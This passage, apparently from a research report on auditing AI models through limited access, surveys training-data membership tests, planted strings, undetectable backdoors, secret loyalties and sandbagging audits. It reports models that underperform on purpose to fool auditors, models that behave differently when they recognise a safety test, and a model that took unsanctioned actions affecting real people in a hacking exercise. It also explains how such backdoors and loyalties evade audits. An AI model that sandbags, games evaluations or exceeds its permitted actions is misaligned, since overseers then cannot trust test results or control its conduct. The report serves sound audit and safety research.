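Early studies reported much better results because their members and non-members differed in more than membership. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Anyone can tell that an article about a 2023 election is recent without using a model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that another team trained a simple classifier on the words in WikiMIA's articles. Without querying the model, the classifier caught 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published attack.

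Wang's team avoided this problem by using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data and saved copies of the models during training. For the copy saved at step 97,000, the team treated text used before that step as members and text used after it as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups should differ only by chance. Four classifiers given only the text performed at about chance in telling the groups apart, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

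None of six published attacks then did significantly better than chance at any of five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013. The tests could therefore have missed a very weak signal, but not one strong enough to help an auditor.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had somewhat more success in *OLMO-DETECT*. They tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using nine kinds of training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The zlib score, one of the earliest and simplest attacks, reached the highest AUC, 0.68. It averaged only 0.59 on data from the first and largest stage of training, so the two benchmarks disagree less than their headline results suggest.

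The main exception was sets of mathematics problems written for training or testing models. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on these sets and 0.59 on everything else. Ordinary mathematical writing from the web was no easier to detect than other text, and repetition in the training data did not explain the difference. These results are encouraging for auditors who suspect benchmark contamination and can get log-probabilities. Two methods that rely only on asking the model questions about a text had an average AUC of 0.49, which is about chance.

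Shi and colleagues also repeated the test without matching the two groups, and AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the plain loss and fell by 0.31 for the zlib score. An unmatched comparison can therefore hide a real signal as easily as it can create a false one, so an auditor cannot correct for it by discounting high scores.

### What the strongest attack can do

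Weak attacks might explain these poor results, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried the likelihood-ratio attack on a large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

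Training repeatedly on the same texts made them easier to detect. With ten passes through the data, the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. But verdicts on individual texts were unstable. For many texts in the training data, the attack was right about half the time, and retraining the model on the same data in a different order could change its answer.

No small auditor can afford this attack. If a model cost $1 million to train, 128 reference models of the same size would cost $128 million, and frontier models cost far more to train. The auditor would also need the developer's training recipe and a pool of similar data. Banaei and colleagues had one very close reference model instead of 128, and such a model exists only because OLMo's developer published everything needed to make it.

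### Working from text alone

The reference auditor can't see log-probabilities, but can ask a model to continue a text many times and check how closely the continuations match the original. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the first half of a text and request 50 or 100 continuations. They calculate how much of the real second half consists of word sequences that also appear in a continuation, counting only sequences above a minimum length. If the real ending has 200 words and a continuation reproduces one run of 12 and another of 8, the coverage is 10%. The auditor can use the highest coverage among the continuations as the membership score.

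With 10,000 queries, the reference auditor can test 100 texts using 100 continuations each, or 200 texts using 50 each. For passages of 512 words, the queries would cost about $41 at the GPT-6.1 Sol price, not counting any hidden reasoning.

On passages from books, the method had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5. The members were famous books and the non-members were recent ones, so much of this performance could come from differences in fame or date. Hallinan and colleagues therefore built a harder test from Wikipedia, using the 2016 version of an article's summary as the member and a heavily edited later version as the non-member. The table compares results on this test with those on an ordinary test that splits different articles by date.

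| Model | AUC, different articles split by date | AUC, old and new versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The newer models look easier to audit in the first test and harder in the second. The second result is more believable because both versions in that test concern the same subject. Hallinan and colleagues take the decline as a sign that newer models protect their training data better, but it could also mean that these models have learned enough about each subject to continue either version equally well.

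Testing many texts together only partly makes up for such a weak signal. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.55 means that the average scores of members and non-members differ by 0.18 standard deviations. An auditor would need about 390 texts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which takes about 39,000 queries at 50 per text. The reference auditor's 10,000 queries give about a 35% chance. With an AUC of 0.64, an 80% chance would take about 4,800 queries.

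A cheaper method tests a whole dataset by checking whether examples from it help the model predict other text in it. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) have the model predict a single token of a document twice, once from the document's preceding text alone and once with passages from three similar documents in the same dataset added before that text. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra passages show it the style and vocabulary and often correct a wrong prediction. If the model has memorized the document, they are more likely to make a correct prediction wrong. The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse. In one example, the extra passages corrected two predictions and made 11 worse in a patent from the training data, for a score of 0.85. In a newer patent, they corrected ten and made one worse, for a score of 0.09.

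Only about a tenth of positions change, so Lau and colleagues test 16 positions per document, chosen from wording it shares with the extra passages. An audit of 100 documents takes 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 calls. On 11 older open models, the test distinguished datasets in the training data from newer ones with an average AUC of 0.952. The newer datasets date from after the models' training, so the comparison has some of the same weakness as WikiMIA. Lau and colleagues argue that a difference in date would not easily explain why helpful examples make predictions worse.

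The method failed on current commercial models. It needs only the model's output, but the API must let the customer write the start of the reply, and some providers have withdrawn that option. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered like an assistant instead of continuing the document, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but their scores for datasets they had probably trained on were close to those for datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues think these models already predict common text so well that the extra passages change too few predictions for the method to detect.

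### When the model recites the text

A long passage reproduced word for word is much better evidence than any of these scores. The auditor gives the model the opening of a text, asks it to continue, and compares the output with the original. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. Given the first words of an article about bounties on coalition troops, ChatGPT continued it exactly as the newspaper had printed it.

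When a model reproduces a passage from a text, an auditor can judge how strongly this suggests training on the text by counting the plausible alternatives. If the auditor tries P prompts and each has U continuations that are about equally plausible, a model that never trained on the text has at most about a P/U chance of producing the real one. For example, a 50-token passage with two equally plausible choices at each token has 2^50 possible versions, or about 10^15. Even after 10,000 prompts, the chance of a coincidental match would be about one in 100 billion. This is only an illustration, because real choices are neither equally plausible nor independent, but it shows why the passage should be long and hard to guess. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence, because a model could do that without having trained on the text.

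The prompt must not contain the passage, and the model must not have web search, or it could copy the text instead of remembering it. An auditor also can't tell from recitation where the developer got the text. A famous paragraph may have reached the training data through reviews and quotations, even if the developer excluded the book. An accurate summary is even weaker evidence that the book was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarize their books, and point out that a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

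Failure to recite a text is very weak evidence that it was not in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, but none was practical to extract. Even for the easiest one, an auditor would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce the next 50 tokens correctly. A recitation test therefore has very low power, though its false-alarm rate is also very low. It suits auditors who need one convincing example more than those who want to know how much of an archive a developer used.

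### Testing a whole dataset

A model that trained on a benchmark's file may have learned the order of its questions, which can be evidence of contamination. Lau and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Oren and colleagues that uses this. The auditor calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for many random orders of the questions. If the model never trained on the file and the published order is arbitrary, that order is equally likely to take any rank among them. If the model gives the published order a higher probability than all of 999 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/1,000.

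The order test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. It needs no comparison set, because every version contains the same questions. It doesn't work if the benchmark lists its questions from easy to hard, since a model might assign that order a higher probability without having trained on it. It also misses training on the benchmark if the developer shuffled the questions first. The main obstacle for an auditor with a small budget is that the test requires log-probabilities for the whole file. An auditor who sees only text output can give the model one question and ask for the next, but this tests for recitation instead.

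An auditor can also write new questions in the same style as the published ones and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets. If the model answers 80% of the published questions correctly and 75% of the new ones, the auditor needs about 1,090 questions in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That many queries is affordable, but the gap may exist only because the new questions are harder.

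Dataset inference adds up weak membership scores over many texts. The auditor compares a suspect set, such as a newspaper's published articles, with a held-out set that the developer cannot have used. If the model finds the suspect set significantly more familiar, the auditor concludes that it was in the training data. The number of pairs needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level is

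n = (1.64 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average difference in score within a pair divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Banaei and colleagues measured a d of 0.71 with their ideal reference model, so 13 pairs are enough, even though the same scores caught only 3.8% of individual documents. When they used the published version of OLMo from before the final stage of training as the reference, d fell to 0.27 and the test needed 87 pairs.

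These small numbers depend on well-matched pairs. Banaei and colleagues also compared 13 scientific papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which they had inserted. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The papers they did insert had made all scientific papers more familiar to the model, and on average this side effect was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a particular paper. Testing more papers would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

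*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) examines the same danger with blog posts, where using a held-out set that differs from the suspect set can lead to a false accusation. It proposes generating the held-out set artificially, which would help the many authors who have no suitable unpublished work. The auditor would still have to show that the generated text doesn't score as less familiar merely because a machine wrote it.

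### Planting a string before publication

A publisher who plans ahead can avoid having to find a fair comparison. Before posting an article, the publisher makes a list of N random strings, such as "vR8xJ4tG-603d", picks one at random and hides it in the page's code. After a developer releases a new model, an auditor calculates the model's loss on every string in the list and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. If the planted string ranks kth, the p-value is k/N.

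Suppose the list has 1,000 strings and the planted one has the third-lowest loss. The p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the developer never used the page, the model's ranking of the strings is independent of the draw, so the planted string was equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks and had a 0.3% chance of being in the top three. This holds even if the model has quirks that give some strings a lower loss, because the publisher was no more likely to draw those strings than any others. The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data and no reference models.

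According to Zhang and colleagues, this proof requires that the publisher draw the string uniformly at random and that the choice not affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless string that no reader sees should meet the second condition, but a catchy invented word might spread to other websites. The publisher should also deposit the list and the result of the draw with a third party beforehand, so that nobody can suspect it of choosing the string after seeing the ranking.

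An auditor with text-only access can't calculate losses, but can apply the same principle with multiple-choice questions. Suppose a publisher gives each of 20 articles a reference code drawn at random from a separate list of ten. The auditor later makes 20 queries, one per article, each giving the model the article's title and the ten codes on its list in random order and asking which code is right. A model that never trained on the articles has a 10% chance of being right each time, so it would get two right on average, and would get seven or more right only about 0.24% of the time.

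The false-alarm rate is therefore easy to control, but the test may often miss text that was in the training data. Developers often clean web pages before training, which could remove hidden strings, and a model may not memorize a string it processed only once. The results for repeated papers suggest that planting the same string on many pages would help, though developers may also remove duplicates. The method can't test text published before the publisher started planting strings.

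To watermark a text, the publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then has a language model write or reword the text with a slight preference throughout for words from one list. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have detected this preference with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. The method suits a company that wants to know whether a rival trained on its chatbot's output better than it suits a novelist, who would have to let a model write or reword the novel.

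### Whether a membership score can prove anything

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership scores can never prove that a developer used a text. A convincing accuser has to show that a model trained on all the same data except that text would be unlikely to produce such a score. Nobody outside the company can train that model, so the accuser has to compare the text with other texts. Zhang and colleagues examine three ways to choose the comparison texts and reject all three.

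Texts published after the model's training ended cannot be in the training data, but they differ from the suspect texts in date and subject, which is the flaw in WikiMIA. Texts from just before and just after that date are more alike, but using them limits the auditor to a narrow period. The developer may also have collected that source a year earlier, so none of the suspect texts would be in the training data. Companies also sometimes add newer data without changing the official cutoff date.

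The third option is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. However, the final version is usually more polished than the drafts, and other web pages discuss it after publication. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles that use the name. An auditor using this test would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the books.

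Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag texts or images that merely resemble training data, and warned that a company could use this to discredit an auditor in court. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer can forge a training log that makes the same model appear to have been trained without the disputed item, so a log supplied by the developer is not enough to clear the developer.

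Researchers can measure false-alarm rates on open models, as Shi and colleagues did, but an accuser cannot check whether those rates hold beyond the models and texts tested, for a closed model with unknown training data. An auditor who has the training recipe can build a good reference model. Banaei and colleagues found that a second OLMo model, trained on the same data in a different order, was nearly as useful as their ideal reference model, needing 14 pairs instead of 13. But a developer that shares its recipe has usually published its data too, so the auditor can search the data directly.

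The most promising reply is to make the comparison fair before publication, as Banaei and colleagues did with their coin flips. Benchmark writers could prepare twice as many questions as they need, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. Any later difference in the model's accuracy or loss between the halves could then come only from chance or from publication, and the auditor can calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a difference that large. Random selection also solves the problem that newly written questions may be harder. The test doesn't show how the published half reached the model. The developer may have excluded the benchmark's own file but trained on a forum where people discussed the answers. That distinction might decide a copyright case, but it hardly matters for benchmark contamination, because the score is inflated either way.

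## Failures that queries miss

Some failures appear only under a particular condition, or trigger, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. Asking more questions of the same kind hardly improves the chance of finding such a failure, although it does help with failures that are merely rare.

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, whatever the subject, 3,000 random questions will very probably expose it. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer only when the message contains a particular five-word phrase is much harder to catch, even if the phrase works every time. If each word could be any of 10,000 common words, there are 10^20 possible phrases. An auditor who tries 10,000 of them has a one in 10^16 chance of including the right one. With a budget a million times larger, the chance is still only one in 10^10.

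If a chatbot fails only under a certain condition, its overall failure rate is the share of queries that meet the condition multiplied by the failure rate on those queries. The overall rate can therefore be tiny even if the chatbot fails every time the condition is met. Suppose one query in ten million mentions a particular small company, and the chatbot always gives a false answer about it. A service with 100 million queries a day then gives ten such answers a day. An auditor who thinks to ask about the company needs only one query, while a random sample of 10,000 real queries has a 0.1% chance of including one that mentions it.

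Many triggers are neither secret nor deliberate. A chatbot might fail only in one language, after a certain date, or when it has access to a tool. An auditor who suspects such a condition can test it separately. If 300 queries meet the condition and none produces a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate under that condition. The reference auditor can check 33 conditions this way.

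A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model along with a trigger. If the backdoor is crudely made, an auditor can find it without knowing the trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes a small model that declares its love for a politician when a user writes "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". Even the most selective version did so for about 1% of inputs without that sentence. If ordinary prompts produced the declaration that often, 300 of them would probably reveal it. Failures with accidental triggers may also appear on other inputs, since nobody has tried to confine them to one exact condition.

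### A backdoor that querying cannot find

A careful attacker can do much better. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have planted a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use this example to introduce a theorem:

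If one-way functions exist, for every training procedure, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model.

Under this guarantee, even an auditor who can query both the clean model and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. Seeing some of the attacker's doctored inputs does not help anyone else create new ones. The attacker can turn any application into an approved one with a small change, so every query may be close to a failure that the auditor never finds.

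The theorem has four assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.
- The auditor has limited computing power. An auditor who could try every possible input would find the backdoor.
- The trainer is malicious and keeps a secret key.
- The model is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject".

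The theorem does not formally cover chatbots, but there is no obvious reason why free text would be easier to check. It also applies only to auditing by queries. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the model's weights. In a separate result, they showed that, under further cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor in two simple kinds of network can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and training data.

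*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common kind of attack cannot achieve this level of secrecy. In this attack, information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from 1,000 examples, a defender with 1,000 labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it. In experiments on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

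Kaneko's proof offers little reassurance to an outside auditor because it assumes a defender who has the model's weights and many examples of the trigger, and a black-box auditor has neither. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

Both results concern deliberate attacks. An accidental failure has no secret key, so the theorem gives no reason to think it is impossible to find. But 10,000 queries can miss a failure that has no cryptographic protection, as the example of the small company shows.

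### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026, tested how much an auditor has to know to find one. The researchers planted a loyalty to one politician in seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them for that politician's benefit, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. The three main models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of those where the user supported a different politician.

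The researchers tried five techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its reply, writing the start of a supposedly hidden scratchpad, having it continue raw text, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. The paper calls all five black-box, but the last four need gray-box access.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate for each technique and model | Detection rate for each model, all techniques combined |
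|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The politician's name | 0–17% | 0–6% |
| Both the condition and the name | 0–33% | 1–17% |

Knowing the condition without the name did not help, probably because the models refuse to help an extremist who supports the wrong politician.

Each figure in the middle column comes from only 30 replies, so a zero is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The replies were also not fully independent, because the researchers sampled ten prompts three times each. Combining the techniques gives 150 replies per model and lowers the bound to about 2%. Across all seven models and the three levels without the name, the techniques produced no detections in 3,150 replies. One technique might still work occasionally on one model, but probably none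 of them works well in general.

An auditor can make up for a low detection rate per reply by asking again. The 17% figure comes from asking one model directly, and at that rate ten replies would give an 84% chance of at least one revealing answer. Recognizing that answer is harder, because models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions about them. In the study, a language model acting as judge flagged 106 replies as revealing the planted loyalty. The researchers checked these by hand and rejected 35, but they knew the real loyalty, which an auditor would not.

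The investigator agent Petri did no better without the name. With both the name and the condition, it got the three main models to behave loyally in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model behaved loyally in 70% of conversations before anyone had planted a loyalty in it, and in 40% afterward. A model that gives in to a desperate user can look loyal to whichever politician the user mentions. The five simpler techniques produced no confirmed detections on the unaltered models.

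An auditor can check for this by changing the politician's name. When the researchers tried this on one model, using the five techniques and full knowledge of the loyalty, they got 9 detections in 50 replies for the right politician and 2 to 4 in 50 for each of four others. The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are too small to settle any single comparison.

Without a suspect, the auditor would have to search. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under ten conditions, with 20 ten-turn conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 queries, which is 20 times the reference auditor's budget.

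An accidental loyalty might be easier to find. One of the seven models was less selective than the others, encouraging extreme acts in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians and in 5 of 100 in which the user held no extreme views. An auditor who held 100 ordinary political conversations would very probably find an accidental loyalty that showed this often. The five techniques still detected nothing in this model until the auditor knew the politician's name. They relied mostly on questions about loyalty, and it would have been better to hold conversations in which the loyalty shows. An attacker with more resources, though, could probably plant a loyalty that is harder to find than these.

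### Sandbagging

A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability on an evaluation. For example, a model that can help write malware might fail a hacking test, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. Sandbagging is hard to detect from outside because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. This team had the models' weights, which gave it much more access than a black-box auditor has, but it could not train the models in the first phase.

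The auditors spent 160 person-hours on this phase, twice the reference auditor's total. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones of sandbagging. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, which raised their score to two out of five. Declaring every model honest would have got three right. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging.

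| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Auditors' estimate, first phase | Auditors' estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors probably exaggerated these figures, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model. But in the first phase they also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

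Cedar fooled the auditors because it imitated a real, weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its mistakes were the kind an honest but less capable model makes. But the honest models had harmless quirks that looked suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers even took its accuracy of 49.9% as a sign that it was aiming for exactly half. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected better from a model of its apparent size and accused it of holding back.

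The auditors relied mainly on changing the prompt and looking for a jump in the score. This failed because honest models also improved, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Different honest models responded to different prompts, so comparing each audited model with a trusted one was also misleading.

Training worked better. The auditors trained each model on one correct solution to a task and then tested it on the other tasks. This restored both sandbaggers' full performance wherever Taylor and colleagues tried it. They tried it on Oak's hacking tasks only after the game, because the auditors had run out of time.

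Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it because removal does not require deciding whether the model sandbagged. Someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it and use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. To accuse a model of sandbagging, the auditor also has to show that an honest model would not have improved as much. Some honest models did improve. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, and most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because they could copy winning moves against an opponent that always played the same way. The gain can also misstate how much ability a model was hiding. After training, Oak scored about 35 points higher on the hacking tasks, but the password raised its score by only 13.

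The reference auditor cannot train the model. The closest substitute is to include worked examples in the prompt, but the auditors in the game tried this along with other prompts and could not tell the sandbaggers from the honest models.

Cruder sandbagging is easier to catch. In a practice round with simpler models, the auditors detected one of two sandbaggers by reading its answers and accused no honest models. Those sandbaggers had learned from instructions to underperform, so some of their mistakes looked deliberate. The study had ten models and one team of auditors across both rounds, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate.

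It is also unclear how closely these models resemble ones that sandbag without anyone intending it. A model that plans to underperform could be easier to catch than Cedar if it reveals the plan in its written reasoning, or harder if it adapts to the auditor's methods. Sandbagging can also arise without a plan, for example if a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it.

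### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, a recognizable audit will not trigger the misbehavior, no matter how many queries the auditor sends.

Recent models often recognize tests. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's audit of the same model, awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The two figures measure different things, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's figure counts only cases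 in which the model's internal activations linked the suspicion to a choice.

Other developers' models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the models that could tell when they were being evaluated.

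An auditor who searches replies for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will miss some cases, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. UK AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

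It matters more to an auditor whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, and an outsider can check this with paired prompts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results tentative, and they come from one task.

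To detect an effect as large as Fable 5.2's with 80% power, an auditor needs only about 31 runs with the line and 31 without it, though each run of an agent can involve many queries. If the line changes the model's behavior, results on this task depend on whether the model expects a test. Finding no change is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized the test both with and without the line. For the same reason, even the 34% could be lower than the rate in real use.

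In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results considerably, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse.

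A model may therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood the test's purpose. For example, an agent warned not to delete a folder may delete it to finish the job if it thinks the exercise tests persistence, even though it would have stopped for a real customer. This may also explain why Fable 5.2's behavior changed in response to a single line saying that the benchmark measured how agents behave, which comes close to stating the purpose. Different models could also respond differently.

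Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because OpenAI has records of real use. An outside auditor usually has none, so cannot tell whether a test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Realistic prompts make both errors less likely, but they do not show how large the remaining error is.

Failures that nobody planted can be easy to detect under the right conditions. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access turned on and the usual cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. But an auditor who could only exchange text with the model would never have seen these actions,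 however many questions they asked, because the model needed internet access to take them.

Newer models behaved better when the researchers examined the same problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Either would produce good behavior in a test, but only improved training would give users reason to expect it outside the test.

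## What each further level of access adds

Auditors disagree about how much they lose when they can only query a system. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit and give five reasons. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog mathbabe.

Nobody can test every possible input, so according to Casper and colleagues, a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and will tend to miss jailbreaks, backdoors and other failures outside the usual test sets. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated actual people.

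That is a good answer for a tool that has already made thousands of decisions. But O'Neil gets her data from the companies, sometimes because a regulator requires it. Such records count as outside-the-box access, and a journalist with an API key doesn't have them. They also cover only past use, so if a particular phrase triggers a hidden behavior, the behavior won't appear in the records until somebody uses that phrase.

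The two sides also disagree about whether an auditor should care how a system reaches its decisions. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs to pass them. O'Neil says the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. But passing once doesn't show that a system will keep passing. A screening tool that relies on postcodes might treat this year's applicants equally and next year's unequally, because different people apply. An auditor who knows the tool uses postcodes can predict this problem, while one who sees only outcomes has to keep repeating the test.

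O'Neil accepts that black-box audits can't examine a system's components separately and do little to help repair it, but says an auditor's job is only to decide whether something is going wrong. Auditors who were also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find them, especially fixable ones. She is right about the conflict of interest, but components can affect the verdict too. Suppose a chatbot withholds poison recipes only because a separate filter blocks them. If a company built a product on the same model without the filter, that product would be dangerous, and an audit of the original chatbot would not have revealed the danger.

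Both sides consider black-box explanations of individual decisions unreliable. O'Neil thinks almost all explanations of algorithms are nonsense. Casper and colleagues point out that people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation, for example in the EU.

O'Neil is right about outcomes, such as whether a lender approved similar Black and White applicants equally often last year, because more access to the model would hardly improve the answer. Casper and colleagues are right about claims involving untested inputs, abilities the model doesn't normally show, or the cause of a failure. Researchers have measured some of the gains that extra access brings for these claims.

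### Log-probabilities

Log-probabilities let an auditor read a probability directly instead of estimating it from many replies. Suppose a borderline applicant has a 55% chance of approval under one name and 45% under another. An auditor who sees only text needs about 390 replies per name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With log-probabilities, one query per name gives both figures, though they vary slightly between requests. Log-probability tracking also detects changes to a model at about a sixteenth of the cost of the best text-only method.

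Log-probabilities also help an auditor search for prompts that cause failures. Suppose a change of wording raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in 10,000. Both versions would almost always produce a refusal, so an auditor who sees only the text would be unlikely to notice the difference. With log-probabilities, the auditor can see the increase, keep the new wording and try another change.

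Log-probabilities help less with models that reason before they answer. The log-probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning the model has written, which may differ between attempts, so the auditor has to go back to sampling many attempts. Many APIs also return log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens, which may not include the harmful one. Even an exact log-probability can be poor evidence for the claim an auditor wants to make, as the tests of training data showed.

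### Control of the prompt and the start of the reply

Most developer APIs let customers write the system prompt, so the reference auditor can already test a model under different instructions. Fewer allow prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and can be much more powerful.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared prefilling with white-box methods. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

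- One gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claimed not to know the user's gender.
- One followed an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but would not reveal the instruction.
- One gave hints about a secret word but never said it.

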